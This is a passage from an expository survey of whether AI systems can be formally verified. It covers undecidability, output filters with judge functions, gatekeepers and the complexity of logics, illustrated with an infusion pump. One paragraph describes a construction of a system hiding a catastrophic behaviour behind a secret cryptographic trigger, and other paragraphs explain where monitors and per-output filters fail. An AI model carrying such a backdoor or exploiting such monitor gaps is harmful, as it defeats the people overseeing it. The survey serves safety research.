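If C answered well before the limit, d would have time to contradict it, and C would be wrong whichever answer it gave. Since C is always right, it must still be running when d has nearly used up its T steps. Running C inside d adds some overhead, so C itself needs at least a fixed fraction of T steps, on a machine that can simulate programs efficiently.

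The program d is short because, apart from a fixed block of code, it contains only the number T, which takes about log₂ T bits to write down. Doubling the time limit therefore makes d about one bit longer and doubles the work for C. Setting T to 2ᵐ gives a bound for finite machines. An exact checker needs on the order of 2ᵐ steps and roughly m bits of memory on some program whose length is proportional to m.

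Pérez-Acle ran this construction against eight checkers, with time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran each program for the full limit was always right. Each of the other seven was wrong, at every limit, about the program built against it. One of them ran programs for half the limit T, and the program built against it took the forbidden action just after the verdict, at step T/2 + 3. Others searched the code for the forbidden instruction, judged programs by their length or flipped a coin.

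In the worst case, therefore, an exact check before a program runs cannot take much less computation than running the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment that blocks the forbidden action. But d is a problem only for the checker it was built from, and another checker might decide it immediately. The bound also doesn't apply to a verifier that may answer "unknown", or to the average case.

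### Random programs and designed ones

To see how ordinary programs behave, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random ones for a simple machine with three registers, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. Of these, 1.6% were unsafe. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, an 8-step test missed 30.2%, a 16-step test missed 2.9% and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. A 64-step test missed two programs in the whole sample, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. At every length, at least half of the unsafe programs performed the forbidden action within their first six steps.

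Longer tests did not help in the same way with confidentiality, the rule that a program must publish the same values whichever secret it receives. At every test length from 64 steps up, the test wrongly failed between 0.03% and 0.37% of the compliant programs. Pérez-Acle examined the errors at 1,024 and 4,096 steps and found that every one came from a program that publishes the same endless sequence for both secrets but at different speeds, so one run has published more than the other wherever the test stops.

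The safety figures suggest that programs which defeat short tests are rare unless someone designs them. They are very weak evidence about deployed agents, as Pérez-Acle acknowledges. People and AI systems write programs for a purpose, with loops, timers and instructions that wait for a particular event. A short program that counts to a million before it acts would pass every test in this experiment. Pérez-Acle also left out the programs whose correct label could not be established, which are probably the harder ones.

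### Systems built to be provable

The theorems concern arbitrary programs, so a developer can avoid them by not starting from one. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025; the published version of their preprint) recommends starting from a finite set of components that provably have the desired property and a finite set of ways to combine them that provably preserve it. Infinitely many systems can be built this way, and all of them have the property.

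An ordinary neural network, for example, always halts, because it has a finite number of layers and each performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and simple non-linear operations. If the network reads inputs of L bits, a computer could in principle test all 2ᴸ of them. It is therefore decidable whether the network satisfies a given judge function, the program that returns "true" or "false" for each input and output, though the test would usually take far too long.

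Melo and colleagues therefore propose checking each output when the network produces it. The system releases the output if the judge returns "true" and otherwise releases a default output that the judge accepts. Either way, the released output satisfies the judge. This proof does not depend on how the network works, so it holds however large or opaque the network is, provided that the network and the judge both halt.

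The filter guarantees only what the judge checks. In one example from Melo and colleagues, a network estimates the probability that an image shows a cat, and a final function forces the estimate to lie between 0 and 1. The result is always a valid probability, but it may be a poor estimate. They accept that the main practical difficulty is defining the judge.

Suppose a neural network chooses the doses for the infusion pump. A filter can prevent an overdose, whatever the network does, by replacing any dose that would bring the total above 10 ml with zero. Its judge needs only a running total and one comparison. But zero is an acceptable default only because S does not rule out giving too little. If the patient could die without the drug, the judge would have to assess the patient's condition. If the judge had to recognise harm in general, the proof that the system satisfies the judge would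 be just as short, but building the judge would be an unsolved problem.

Young (2025) argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that no specification of a concept like harm can be complete. Young treats both the truth about what is harmful and the specification as random variables, and concludes that the specification always carries less information than the truth contains. Information theory shows only that the specification cannot carry more. To conclude that it carries less, Young relies on the premise that harm is ambiguous and depends on facts outside the specification, which is plausible but assumes most of the conclusion.

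A filter on single outputs can also fail when the system runs in a loop. A language model that writes one answer always halts if its developers cap the answer's length. An agent that calls the model repeatedly may never halt, and a judge that approves each output separately does not assess the whole sequence. For the pump, a judge that looked at one dose at a time might approve six 2 ml doses, for a total of 12 ml. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps. They would like a small number of final states, perhaps 32, so that specialists can examine each one. They add that guaranteed halting makes the alignment question decidable but does not make the system aligned.

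### Admitting only what can be proved

A gatekeeper can take a similar approach to programs that other people or AI systems submit, without determining whether each one is safe. In Pérez-Acle's formulation, it must admit certain safe programs, must refuse all unsafe ones, and may admit or refuse the rest. A gatekeeper that always reaches a decision can meet these requirements exactly when some decidable set contains all the programs it must admit and none that it must refuse. No such set exists if it must admit every safe program, but if it only has to admit programs that load a number and return it, it can decide by reading the code.

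Pérez-Acle lists several mechanisms already in use and the compromise that each involves.

| Mechanism | How it works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| eBPF verifier, for small programs that extend an operating-system kernel | Admits only programs it can prove safe | Some safe programs |
| Gas limit on the Ethereum blockchain | Caps the computation in each transaction | Programs that need to run for longer |
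| Proof-carrying code | Admits only programs that arrive with a valid proof | Infinitely many safe programs |
| Runtime monitor | Lets programs run and blocks the forbidden action | A verdict in advance |
| Trained classifier | Predicts from the code whether a program is safe | Certainty, since it must err or abstain on some programs |

A crude list can leave out many safe models. Pérez-Acle classified every small finite model of a certain kind and compared the results with a list that includes only models in which the forbidden action appears nowhere. The list included 71.9% of the safe models with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. All the safe models it left out contained the action in a place that no run reaches.

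For ordinary software, a verifier that rejects some safe programs is often tolerable, because the programmer can rewrite a rejected program in a form that is easier to prove safe. Proof-carrying code also leaves finding the proof to the program's author, who is likely to know why the program is safe.

### Claims that AI systems cannot be certified

Several recent papers conclude that no such approach can make advanced AI safe. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that a verification procedure can have any two of the properties of being sound, complete and tractable, but not all three. A procedure is tractable if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the system.

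Whether a system meets its specification is undecidable for systems that can run any program. For ordinary feedforward networks the question is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method solves every case unless P = NP. Agarwal notes that deployed language models fall outside the undecidable group because they have fixed context windows and finite precision. The obstacle for them is the amount of computation needed to settle every case, which a verifier can avoid if it is allowed to answer "unknown".

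Agarwal also argues that a tractable verifier can test only finitely many inputs, and so cannot certify behaviour on infinitely many. In Agarwal's example, a classifier takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number exceeds a threshold θ. It counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Classifiers with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those values, so a verifier that tests no input there cannot distinguish them. But a verifier that can read the classifier's parameters can compare θ with 0.05 without testing any inputs. The conclusion depends on assuming that a verifier has access only to a system's outputs. That assumption fits benchmarks well, but a proof works from the system's description, which is finite even when the set of possible inputs is infinite.

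*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) presents five mathematical barriers to safe AI, one of which concerns the computation needed for verification. Yao shows how to construct a system from any logical formula with m true-or-false variables. The system reads m bits and acts safely exactly when those bits make the formula true. It is perfectly safe only if all 2ᵐ inputs make the formula true, and no known method can determine this efficiently for every formula. If any input is unsafe, the error rate is at least 2⁻ᵐ, so the result also covers verifiers that tolerate an error rate below that.

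Yao applies this to a tolerance of one error in a billion. But the proof covers that tolerance only when it is smaller than 2⁻ᵐ, which requires m to be at most 29, and 29 bits allow only about 540 million inputs, which a computer can test one by one. To extend the conclusion to more capable systems, Yao would have to assume that the tolerance shrinks exponentially as the input grows.

Another barrier, the claim that safe networks occupy zero volume in the space of all parameter settings, holds only if no network exceeds the required safety margin. Yao counts a network as safe if its margin is at least the required amount, and argues that an arbitrarily small change to the parameters can bring the margin below that amount. This can be true of a network that only just meets the requirement. But Yao also states that the margin varies continuously with the parameters, so a network that exceeds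 the requirement will still meet it after any small enough change. Such networks therefore fill a positive volume. Safe policies were rare in Yao's own sample of 50,000 random linear policies, but 0.372% did meet a safety threshold.

Yao's construction of a system with a hidden trigger is more relevant to a single system. The system behaves catastrophically only when given a secret cryptographic key, so finding the fault is as hard as breaking the cryptography. This is a good reason not to trust an opaque system from an adversary. A gatekeeper that requires a proof would reject such a system without having to find the trigger.

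Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, distinguishes more carefully between a class and a single case. Großmann cites the results of Agarwal and Yao but accepts that they are worst-case results, and that developers may be able to solve narrow, well-specified problems under restricted conditions. The claim that alignment is unsolvable depends on requiring a guarantee across open-ended deployment conditions. Complexity theory adds little to this, because if nobody can write down the conditions, there is no adequate K to reason from, however fast the verifier is. Großmann makes a similar objection to Guaranteed Safe AI, whose guarantees depend on an accurate world model.

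Großmann also argues that aligned systems can form a harmful group. Two infusion pumps may each have a valid proof that the patient gets at most 20 mg, but if a nurse connects both to the same patient, together they can deliver 40 mg. Each proof relies on K2, the premise that the patient gets the drug only from that pump.

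## Which logics always give an answer, and what can they express?

Restricting the logic, like restricting which programs a developer may submit, can avoid the undecidability theorems. If K, D and S all use a weak enough language, entailment is decidable, and a verifier for that language can be both sound and complete. But such a language cannot express some facts and requirements.

Levesque and Brachman (1985), in *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, describe this as a tradeoff between expressiveness and tractability. In their example, a robot must find out whether it is raining, and where its umbrella is, before it can act. If it relies on a general first-order prover, it may wait forever for the answer to a minor question. A time limit would end the wait, but whether the robot then got "yes" or "unknown" would depend on the prover's internal workings as well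 as the knowledge base. With a suitably restricted language, the answer depends only on what the knowledge base entails.

Levesque and Brachman observe that much of the power of first-order logic lies in what people can leave unsaid. For example, someone can record that Bill or George is Sue's parent without recording which. An ordinary database cannot store such a fact, so answering a question from it takes little more than looking up and counting entries. In first-order logic, each "or" may give a reasoner two cases to consider. Brachman and Levesque (2005) calculate in lecture slides that 30 either/or facts can produce about a billion combinations.

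Propositional logic keeps "or" but has no objects, quantifiers or numbers. A verifier can decide entailment by trying every way of making the n basic statements true or false, of which there are 2ⁿ. The problem is co-NP-complete and so, like NP-hard problems, has no polynomial-time method unless P = NP. ("Complete" has a third meaning here. A problem is complete for a class of problems if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it.)

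Propositional logic can express the premise "if the pump's rate and running time are within their limits, the dose is within its limit", but it can derive that premise from 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 only if someone encodes the numbers bit by bit.

### Rules and ontologies

Datalog is a language of rules of the form "if A and B, then C", with variables for objects. In *Complexity and Expressive Power of Logic Programming*, Dantsin, Eiter and colleagues use a steam engine to illustrate the simplest kind of rule, which has no variables. The engine must shut down if it overheats or leaks. A closed valve and a loss of pressure together mean a leak, and each condition is signaled by its own gauge. Given both signals, a program derives the closed valve and the pressure loss, then the leak, then the shutdown. After that no rule adds anything new, so the program stops. Every Datalog program eventually reaches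 such a point, because finitely many objects and relations allow only finitely many facts.

For a fixed set of rules, the time needed to answer a Datalog query grows polynomially with the number of facts. If the rules are also part of the input, the problem is EXPTIME-complete, so the worst cases take exponential time. Plain Datalog has no "not", no "or" in a conclusion and no way to refer to an unnamed object. But its rules can refer to themselves, which suits permissions that people pass on. For example, the rule "if X may act for Y, and Y can read a file, then X can read it" covers chains of delegation of any length.

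Checking one table of permissions is therefore easy, but no general method can confirm that a new access policy never grants anything the old one refused, if both are written in Datalog. Dantsin and colleagues report that no algorithm can decide, for every pair of Datalog programs, whether the first program's results lie within the second's whatever the starting facts.

Adding functions to Datalog also makes it undecidable. With a symbol for zero and a function for "the next number", four rules define addition and multiplication. A program can then express whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, which no algorithm can decide in general.

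Description logics are languages for ontologies, which are formal vocabularies of classes and relations. The main question is whether every member of one class must also belong to another, a relation called *subsumption*. The small description logic EL has the operators "and" and "is related to some", so it can define a class such as "pump that contains some opioid". SNOMED, a large medical vocabulary, uses EL.

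*Pushing the EL Envelope* (Baader, Brandt and Lutz, 2005) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for an extended version of EL. For each class, the algorithm keeps a list of the classes known to contain it. If B is on the list for A, and an axiom states that every B is a C, the algorithm adds C to the list. Similar rules handle relations. Each step adds an entry to tables of polynomial size, so the algorithm stops after polynomially many steps.

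Adding any one of "not", "or" and "at least two" to EL makes subsumption EXPTIME-complete. Combining numeric comparisons can also make subsumption harder. An ontology can define an unsafe pump as one whose maximum dose is above 20 mg, and the subsumption algorithm still runs in polynomial time. If the language also has "at most", to define the safe pumps, polynomial time is no longer guaranteed. Every number is either at most 20 or above 20, so the two comparisons together introduce "or". EL also cannot calculate the dose from the rate and the time.

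ALC is a richer description logic that also has "not", "or" and "is related only to". It can define an agent whose tools are all read-only. *Attributive concept descriptions with complements* (Schmidt-Schauß and Smolka, 1991) proved that comparing two ALC descriptions is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. With general axioms about the classes, the comparison becomes EXPTIME-complete.

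SROIQ, the logic behind the web ontology language OWL 2, adds counting, named individuals and rules about chains of relations, such as "whoever manages an agent's owner may stop the agent". Kazakov proved in *SRIQ and SROIQ are Harder than SHOIQ* that reasoning in SROIQ can take doubly exponential time, even for a procedure that always guesses correctly. The proof uses ontologies of modest size that force every possible world to contain a sequence of 2^(2ⁿ) segments, which is about 10³⁰⁸ for n = 10. Krötzsch (2011) noted that the second exponential tends to be small in practice, because it comes from complex chains of relations, which few ontologies contain.

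A small change to a language can make reasoning in it much harder. Levesque and Brachman compared two languages that differ in one operator. The smaller language can describe a person whose friends are all doctors, and deciding subsumption in it takes quadratic time. The larger one can also describe a person whose *male* friends are all doctors, and deciding subsumption in it is co-NP-hard.

Subsumption in the ontology language KL-ONE, the problem of deciding whether one concept includes another, is undecidable because of a feature called role-value maps. A role-value map states that two chains of relations lead to the same objects, for instance that an agent's approvers are exactly its owners' managers. *Subsumption in KL-ONE is Undecidable* (Schmidt-Schauß, 1988) treats chains of relations as strings of symbols and role-value maps as equations between strings. An algorithm for subsumption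 would then also decide whether one equation follows from others in an algebraic structure called a group, a problem mathematicians had proved undecidable in the 1950s. If each relation leads to at most one object, so that an agent has at most one approver, subsumption is decidable and co-NP-complete.

Rather than restrict the language, Doyle and Patil favoured keeping it expressive and accepting a reasoner that misses some inferences. This is safe for verification if the verifier returns "unknown" whenever it fails to find a proof, but users may find it hard to predict which proofs it will find.

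### Finite worlds of any size

Trakhtenbrot's theorem shows that first-order logic as a whole remains undecidable even when we consider only finite worlds, as long as they can be of any finite size. So decidability does not follow from the fact that a real deployment involves only finitely many agents, files and people.

Ignoring infinite worlds only reverses which answers a verifier can always confirm. If a statement fails in some finite world, the verifier can find a counterexample by checking the worlds with one object, then two, then three, and so on. But it can no longer confirm every statement that holds in all finite worlds, so no proof system proves exactly those statements.

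Setting a fixed limit on the number of objects in a world restores decidability. Kuperberg, Brunel and Chemouil (2016) studied the problem of deciding whether a statement is true in some world of at most n objects. For first-order logic, with and without operators for time, they found that the problem's complexity ranges from NP-complete to EXPSPACE-complete, where it needs exponential memory. A proof under such a limit does not cover worlds with more than n objects.

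For some fragments, a verifier can calculate from the statement itself how large a world it needs to check. The Bernays–Schönfinkel class consists of first-order statements that have no function symbols and, when all the quantifiers are at the front, have every "there is" before every "for every". If such a statement is true in some world, it stays true when we remove every object except those it names and one chosen to satisfy each "there is", because the "for every" part already held for all the objects that remain. The statement is therefore true in a world with no more objects than it has names and "there is" quantifiers (or one object, if it has neither). To decide entailment, a verifier puts K, D and the negation of S into this form and checks all worlds up to that size.

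For example, suppose that any number of agents share a lock, and an agent may take it only when nobody holds it. The invariant is that no two agents hold the lock at once. A step that broke the invariant would involve at most three agents, the one taking the lock and two that hold it afterwards. A world with only those agents would contain the same violation, so checking every world of up to three agents is enough to prove that the step preserves the invariant for any number.

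Finding a counterexample in this class is NEXPTIME-complete, so in the worst case it takes exponential time even if the solver guesses correctly at every step. *Bernays-Schönfinkel-Ramsey with Simple Bounds is NEXPTIME-complete* (Voigt and Weidenbach, 2015) shows that allowing comparisons with fixed numbers does not increase this complexity. The class excludes premises in which "there is" follows "for every", such as "for every agent there is a supervisor". Combined with a rule against circular supervision, that premise requires an endless chain of supervisors, which no finite world can contain.

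First-order logic is also decidable if each statement uses at most two variables, but it is undecidable with three. The two-variable case is decidable because every satisfiable statement is true in some finite world whose size is at most exponential in the statement's length.

### Arithmetic without multiplication, and with it

Presburger arithmetic, or linear integer arithmetic, is the theory of whole numbers with addition and order. Its statements combine linear inequalities using "and", "or", "not" and quantifiers over the whole numbers (Chistikov, 2026, *Three views on Presburger arithmetic*). Multiplying by a fixed number is allowed, since 3x is x + x + x, but multiplying two variables is not.

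Mojżesz Presburger proved in 1929 that this theory is complete, so every statement in its language can be proved or disproved. His proof also gives a decision method, *quantifier elimination*, which replaces a statement with an equivalent one that has fewer variables. For example, the statement "there is a whole number z with a < 2z < b" can be rewritten without z, because the smallest even number above a is either a + 1 or a + 2. The equivalent statement is "a + 1 is even and less than b, or a + 2 is even and less than b". Repeating this for every variable leaves a statement about fixed numbers, which a computer can evaluate.

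For the pump's controller, let n be the running time, v the volume released, in twelfths of a millilitre, and w the amount of drug, in sixths of a milligram, so that w = v. The requirement is that for all n, v and w, if v ≤ n, n ≤ 120 and w = v, then w ≤ 120, which is 20 mg. Presburger arithmetic can express this because the top rate is a fixed number. A proof for every combination of top rate r and running time n would need the product r × n, which Presburger arithmetic cannot express.

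Fischer and Rabin (1974) proved in *Super-Exponential Complexity of Presburger Arithmetic* that every decision method for this logic takes at least doubly exponential time on some statements. They also proved lower bounds on the length of proofs, so for some true statements even checking the shortest proof is infeasible. These statements switch repeatedly between "for every" and "there is". Haase, in *A Survival Guide to Presburger Arithmetic*, notes that most applications don't need this. With only "there is" quantifiers, deciding a statement is NP-complete, and it takes polynomial time if the number of variables is also fixed. Haase, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *An efficient quantifier elimination procedure for Presburger arithmetic*, reduced the time for eliminating a block of "there is" quantifiers from doubly to singly exponential.

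Adding multiplication makes the theory undecidable, by the results of Gödel and Church. Adding only the relation "x divides y", with both x and y variable, also makes it undecidable, because this relation can define multiplication, as Julia Robinson showed in 1949. The theory with this relation is still decidable for sentences whose quantifiers are all "there is".

Alfred Tarski proved that the first-order theory of the real numbers remains decidable when it includes multiplication as well as addition and order. In this theory, the pump requirement can include a variable rate r: for all r, t, v and w, if 0 ≤ r ≤ 5, 0 ≤ t ≤ 2, v ≤ r × t and w = 2v, then w ≤ 20. The best-known general method, which George Collins published in 1975, takes time doubly exponential in the number of variables.

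Tarski's arithmetic cannot express "is a whole number", so it cannot describe a controller that counts minutes without limit. Adding a symbol for this property would make the arithmetic undecidable. Adding the sine function would too, because sine is zero exactly at the whole-number multiples of π. The exponential function, which many neural networks use, is a separate case.

### Behaviour over time

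Temporal logic adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to statements about a system's current state. In *model checking*, an algorithm takes a finite graph of states and transitions and decides whether every possible run satisfies a temporal logic statement. To check that something never happens, the algorithm explores every reachable state.

Whether a program eventually answers every request also becomes decidable. In a finite graph, if some run leaves a request unanswered forever, then some run reaches a loop and repeats it forever without answering. The algorithm searches for such loops, and each one is a finite counterexample.

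Standard algorithms for checking requirements in linear temporal logic, which describes single runs, take time proportional to the number of states and exponential in the length of the requirement. Requirements are usually short, but the number of states can double with each extra bit of memory. The pump's controller has at most 121 values for the minute and 121 for the volume in twelfths of a millilitre, giving at most 14,641 states. The requirement is "always, the volume is at most 120", and a designer could add "whenever the alarm sounds, the pump eventually stops". This finite version leaves out unlimited counters and continuous quantities, so it covers only a pump whose volume changes in fixed steps.

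Timed automata, which Rajeev Alur and David Dill introduced in 1990, restore some continuous quantities. A timed automaton has finitely many control states and clocks that all run at the same speed. It can reset a clock or compare it with a fixed whole number. A clock has infinitely many possible readings, but what can happen next depends only on the whole part of each reading (up to the largest number in any comparison), which fractional parts are zero, and how the other fractional parts are ordered. The infinitely many states therefore fall into finitely many groups, which a verifier can search. Deciding whether a timed automaton can reach a forbidden state is PSPACE-complete.

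Hybrid automata are more general, because their continuous variables can change at different rates or follow differential equations, as the concentration of a drug in the blood does. Whether a hybrid automaton can reach a forbidden state is undecidable in general. In 1995 Thomas Henzinger and colleagues proved that this is undecidable even for automata with ordinary clocks plus one stopwatch, a clock that can pause. The pump needs a stopwatch if its two-hour limit counts only the time when it is running. This pump is still easy to verify, but no algorithm can handle every controller of that kind, at least without tolerating small errors.

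### Which requirements on AI systems fit

Each of these logics can express some useful requirements on AI systems. The costs in the table are for the worst case.

| Logic | Cost of a decision | Sample requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic | co-NP-complete | No combination of settings turns on both web access and payments |
| Datalog | Polynomial in the facts, exponential in the rules | The agent cannot reach the payroll file through any chain of delegation |
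| EL | Polynomial | Every tool that can send money is a tool that requires approval |
| ALC | Exponential | An agent whose tools are all read-only is not a payment agent |
| SROIQ | Doubly exponential, even with correct guesses | Every agent has exactly one owner, and the owner's managers may stop it |
| Bernays–Schönfinkel class | Exponential, even with correct guesses | No two agents hold the lock at once, however many there are |
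| Presburger arithmetic | At least doubly exponential | Three agents together make at most 1,000 calls to a tool |
| Real arithmetic | Doubly exponential in the variables, with standard methods | A robot arm stays at least a metre from a given point |
| Linear temporal logic on a finite system | Proportional to the states, exponential in the requirement | Every shutdown request eventually leads to a shutdown |
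| Timed automata | PSPACE-complete | The agent stops within 30 seconds of a shutdown request |

The logic must also be able to express the description D. A limit of 1,000 tool calls is a single linear inequality, but linear inequalities cannot describe an agent that runs arbitrary programs. It is usually easier to verify the component that enforces the limit, such as a counter that blocks call 1,001. Access rules, limits on types and resources, finite protocols and linear bounds suit this approach because a small component can often enforce them.

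If an open-ended requirement adds the word "harmful" to an EL ontology, a verifier will still answer every question in polynomial time, but the answers will depend entirely on the axioms about what counts as harmful. If those axioms list twelve forbidden actions, the verifier can prove only that the agent avoids those twelve.

Intentions are also easy to express in a decidable logic. ALC is a notational variant of a modal logic, and philosophers and computer scientists use modal logics to describe the beliefs and goals of several agents. A verifier can therefore decide whether "the agent does not intend to deceive its operator" follows from other statements about the agent's beliefs and goals. For a neural network, we lack premises that connect its parameters to those beliefs and goals.

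Proofs about an AI system's effects on people also require premises about how people react. A verifier with a Datalog policy can prove that an agent has no permission to email anyone on a blocked list. To prove that the agent's emails never mislead anyone, it would need premises about what each reader already believes and how each email would change those beliefs.

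## What happens when the knowledge base is incomplete, uncertain or inconsistent?

Even in a decidable logic, a verifier can only derive what follows from K and D. K may lack a fact that the proof needs, include it only with a probability, or contain a contradiction. A gap or contradiction has the same logical consequences whatever its source, so whether anyone could gather better facts is a separate question.

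### A missing premise

Without K1, which gives the drug's concentration as 2 mg per ml, the infusion pump's premises fit a hospital where the fluid contains 2 mg per ml and the patient gets at most 20 mg. They also fit a hospital where the fluid contains 3 mg per ml and the pump delivers its full 10 ml, so the patient gets 30 mg. S is true in the first hospital and false in the second, so the remaining premises entail neither S nor its negation.

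A better prover would not help, because there is no proof to find. A verifier could still find the 3 mg situation and report "violated", but this would mean only that the premises allow an overdose, not that the actual pump will deliver one. The counterexample is useful because it shows an engineer which fact is missing. The new premise need not give the exact concentration, since "each ml contains at most 2 mg" is enough. Even if nobody knows the concentration, the verifier can prove that the patient gets at most 20 mg if the fluid contains at most 2 mg per ml. A pharmacist can then check that condition.

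Under the *open-world assumption* of ordinary entailment, a statement that K neither implies nor refutes may be true or false. Records can therefore disagree without contradicting each other. In an example from *Provenance-Enhanced Statements in Knowledge Graphs* (2026), two records give different creators for the same work, which is consistent because the work may have two creators. A reasoner can derive a contradiction only if K also contains the premise that the work has only one creator.

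### The closed-world assumption

Premise K2, that the patient gets the drug from nowhere else, is a negative fact, and knowledge bases rarely list those. Reiter gives the example of an airline schedule in *On Reasoning by Default*. A traveller who finds no direct Air Canada flight from Vancouver to New York concludes that there isn't one. The general rule, called the *closed-world assumption*, treats a basic fact as false if it cannot be deduced from the knowledge base. Listing every pair of cities without a direct flight would be impractical because there are far more such pairs than flights.

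The rule gives correct answers only if the list is complete. As Reiter points out, if nobody knew whether Air Canada flew directly from Vancouver to Chicago, the rule would still produce the conclusion that it did not. Similarly, if a hospital's records list the pump as the patient's only source of the drug, the rule produces K2. But if a nurse has also given the patient a tablet without recording it, the verifier may certify S when S is false.

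The rule can also create a contradiction. Suppose the records show that either the day nurse or the night nurse gave the patient a tablet, but not which. We can't deduce that the day nurse gave it, nor that the night nurse did, so under the rule neither did, which contradicts the records.

The closed-world assumption also makes certificates less durable. A new entry in K can remove a conclusion, so someone has to recheck each certificate whenever K grows. Ordinary entailment doesn't require this because it is *monotonic*, meaning that adding a premise never invalidates a proof.

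### Frame axioms and exceptions

When K includes premises about actions, it must cover what each action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes. This is the *frame problem*. For example, painting an object does not move it, and neither does switching on a light. In first-order logic, each of these facts needs its own statement, called a frame axiom. A description of a hospital ward with 50 possible actions and 100 properties could need nearly 5,000 frame axioms.

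Reiter discusses Erik Sandewall's 1972 proposal to assume that an action leaves every relation unchanged unless a change can be deduced. This removes the need for frame axioms, but facts missing from the knowledge base then lead to false conclusions. For example, raising the bag of a gravity-fed drip makes the fluid flow faster, but if nobody has recorded this, the rule implies that the flow stays the same.

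The *qualification problem* concerns exceptions. Pressing the stop button stops the pump, unless the button is broken, the software has frozen, or something else has gone wrong that nobody thought to list. In Reiter's example, "all birds fly" contradicts the existence of a penguin that doesn't. Writing "all birds fly except penguins, ostriches and fledglings" avoids the contradiction, but a prover must then show that Tweety is none of these before it can conclude that Tweety flies, and it can't do so if K's only fact about Tweety is that Tweety is a bird.

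Reiter's *A Logic for Default Reasoning* (1979) proposed default rules for such cases. A default rule has the form "if A holds, and nothing indicates that B is false, conclude C". Defaults can conflict. In a well-known example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-Monotonic Logic* (2001), Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans normally are not, but Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. A "credulous" reasoner picks one of the two conclusions, while a "skeptical" reasoner draws neither. If pumps that passed inspection are normally safe and pumps under recall normally are not, a credulous verifier might certify a recalled pump that had passed inspection.

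John McCarthy's method, *circumscription*, labels exceptions "abnormal" and considers only situations with as few abnormal things as possible. If every normal stop button works, and nothing implies that this one is abnormal, then it works. McCarthy expressed the method in second-order logic, whose quantifiers also range over properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the use of second-order logic a major computational shortcoming because it has no complete set of proof rules.

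### Why a search cannot confirm every default

First-order entailment is semi-decidable because every entailed statement has a finite proof that a search will eventually find. A default conclusion also requires that its opposite have no proof, and a search may run forever without establishing this. No algorithm can avoid this problem in every case, because first-order logic can encode the halting problem for Turing machines.

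1. Take any machine M, and let K be Turing's first-order description of it.
2. Add the default "if nothing indicates that M ever prints 0, conclude that it never does".
3. K entails that M prints 0 exactly when M does print it.
4. The default conclusion therefore follows exactly when M never prints 0, and no algorithm can confirm every such case.

Default reasoning over first-order logic is therefore not even semi-decidable, and the same argument applies to the closed-world assumption. The default conclusions in this example are all true and include every truth of the form "M never prints 0" that K alone might not prove, but no verifier can confirm them all.

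Circumscription is harder still. *Decidability and definability with circumscription* (1987) measures how hard it is to determine whether one formula holds in every countably infinite minimal model of another. (A minimal model is a situation that fits the premises with as few exceptions as possible.) A semi-decidable question asks whether *some number* passes a mechanical test. The circumscription question has the form "for every set of numbers there is another set of numbers such that…", so even a device that answered every halting question could not settle it. *How Uncomputable is General Circumscription?* (Schlipf, 1986) shows that if uncountable models are allowed, whether a minimal model exists can depend on the continuum hypothesis, which the standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute.

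Restricting the logic can also make circumscription decidable. Lutz and Manière proved in 2024 that it is decidable over first-order logic with two variables, provided that it minimises only properties of single objects and not relations between them. Reasoning with circumscription is still computationally harder than ordinary reasoning in the same logic. Applying the closed-world assumption to a finite database takes little computation, because a program can look through every entry.

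### Premises about probability

K can assign a probability to an uncertain premise, as some world models in Guaranteed Safe AI do, instead of assuming that the premise is true. K then entails a conclusion if the conclusion holds under every probability distribution that fits the premises.

A missing premise can still weaken the bound that K entails. Suppose an overdose requires both the pump's controller and a backup valve to fail, and each fails with probability 1%. If the failures are independent, the probability of an overdose is at most 1 in 10,000. But if K does not state that they are independent, a single power fault might disable both, and K entails only that the probability is at most 1 in 100. In *Extending Automated Deduction for Commonsense Reasoning*, Tammet (2020) proposes a reasoner that multiplies the confidences of the statements behind a conclusion. Tammet offers this multiplication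 as a simple baseline, and it assumes that the statements are independent.

Probable inferences also cannot be chained like the steps of a proof. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most Pennsylvania Dutch are native speakers of German, and most native speakers of German were born in Germany, but it does not follow that most Pennsylvania Dutch were born in Germany.

Adding probability to first-order logic also creates a computability problem. Martín Abadi and Joseph Halpern studied two ways to add it. One describes the chance that a randomly chosen object has some property, as in "1% of pumps have a faulty valve". The other describes the chance that a statement is true, as in "this pump has a faulty valve with probability 1%". They proved that neither logic is semi-decidable, so no proof system can derive every consequence of a set of premises. *On the complexity of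 first-order logics of probability* (Speranski and Grefenshtein, 2026) restates the exact results. The first logic is not semi-decidable even if its language has only a single relation between two objects, and the second even if its language has only a single property.

Speranski and Grefenshtein show that the difficulty remains even in small fragments without addition or multiplication of probabilities, where a statement can only compare one probability with another or with a variable. Their basic idea is to arrange infinitely many non-overlapping events, each with a positive probability, in a table whose rows stand for the whole numbers. Any set of pairs of numbers then corresponds to the event made up of the matching cells. A pair (i, j) is in the set exactly when that event overlaps the cell in row i and column j with positive probability. Statements about events can therefore express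 statements about sets of pairs of numbers, which are enough to define addition and multiplication.

Despite these theorems, a verifier can still calculate the probability of an overdose in one fully specified finite model, such as a pump with a thousand states and known transition probabilities. Both logics are also decidable if the number of objects has a fixed limit. The theorems apply when K makes general statements about any number of objects and only partly determines the probabilities. A world model that covers whatever people and machines might be present could easily do both.

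### What follows from a contradiction

Suppose a technician adds a premise K4, that each ml contains 3 mg, and forgets to delete K1. K now contradicts itself, because 2 is not 3. Since no situation satisfies all the premises, S is true in every situation that does, and K entails S. It also entails that the patient gets a thousand milligrams. The proof that the pump is safe takes two steps:

1. From K1, infer "K1 is true or the pump is safe".
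2. K4 implies that K1 is false, so the pump is safe.

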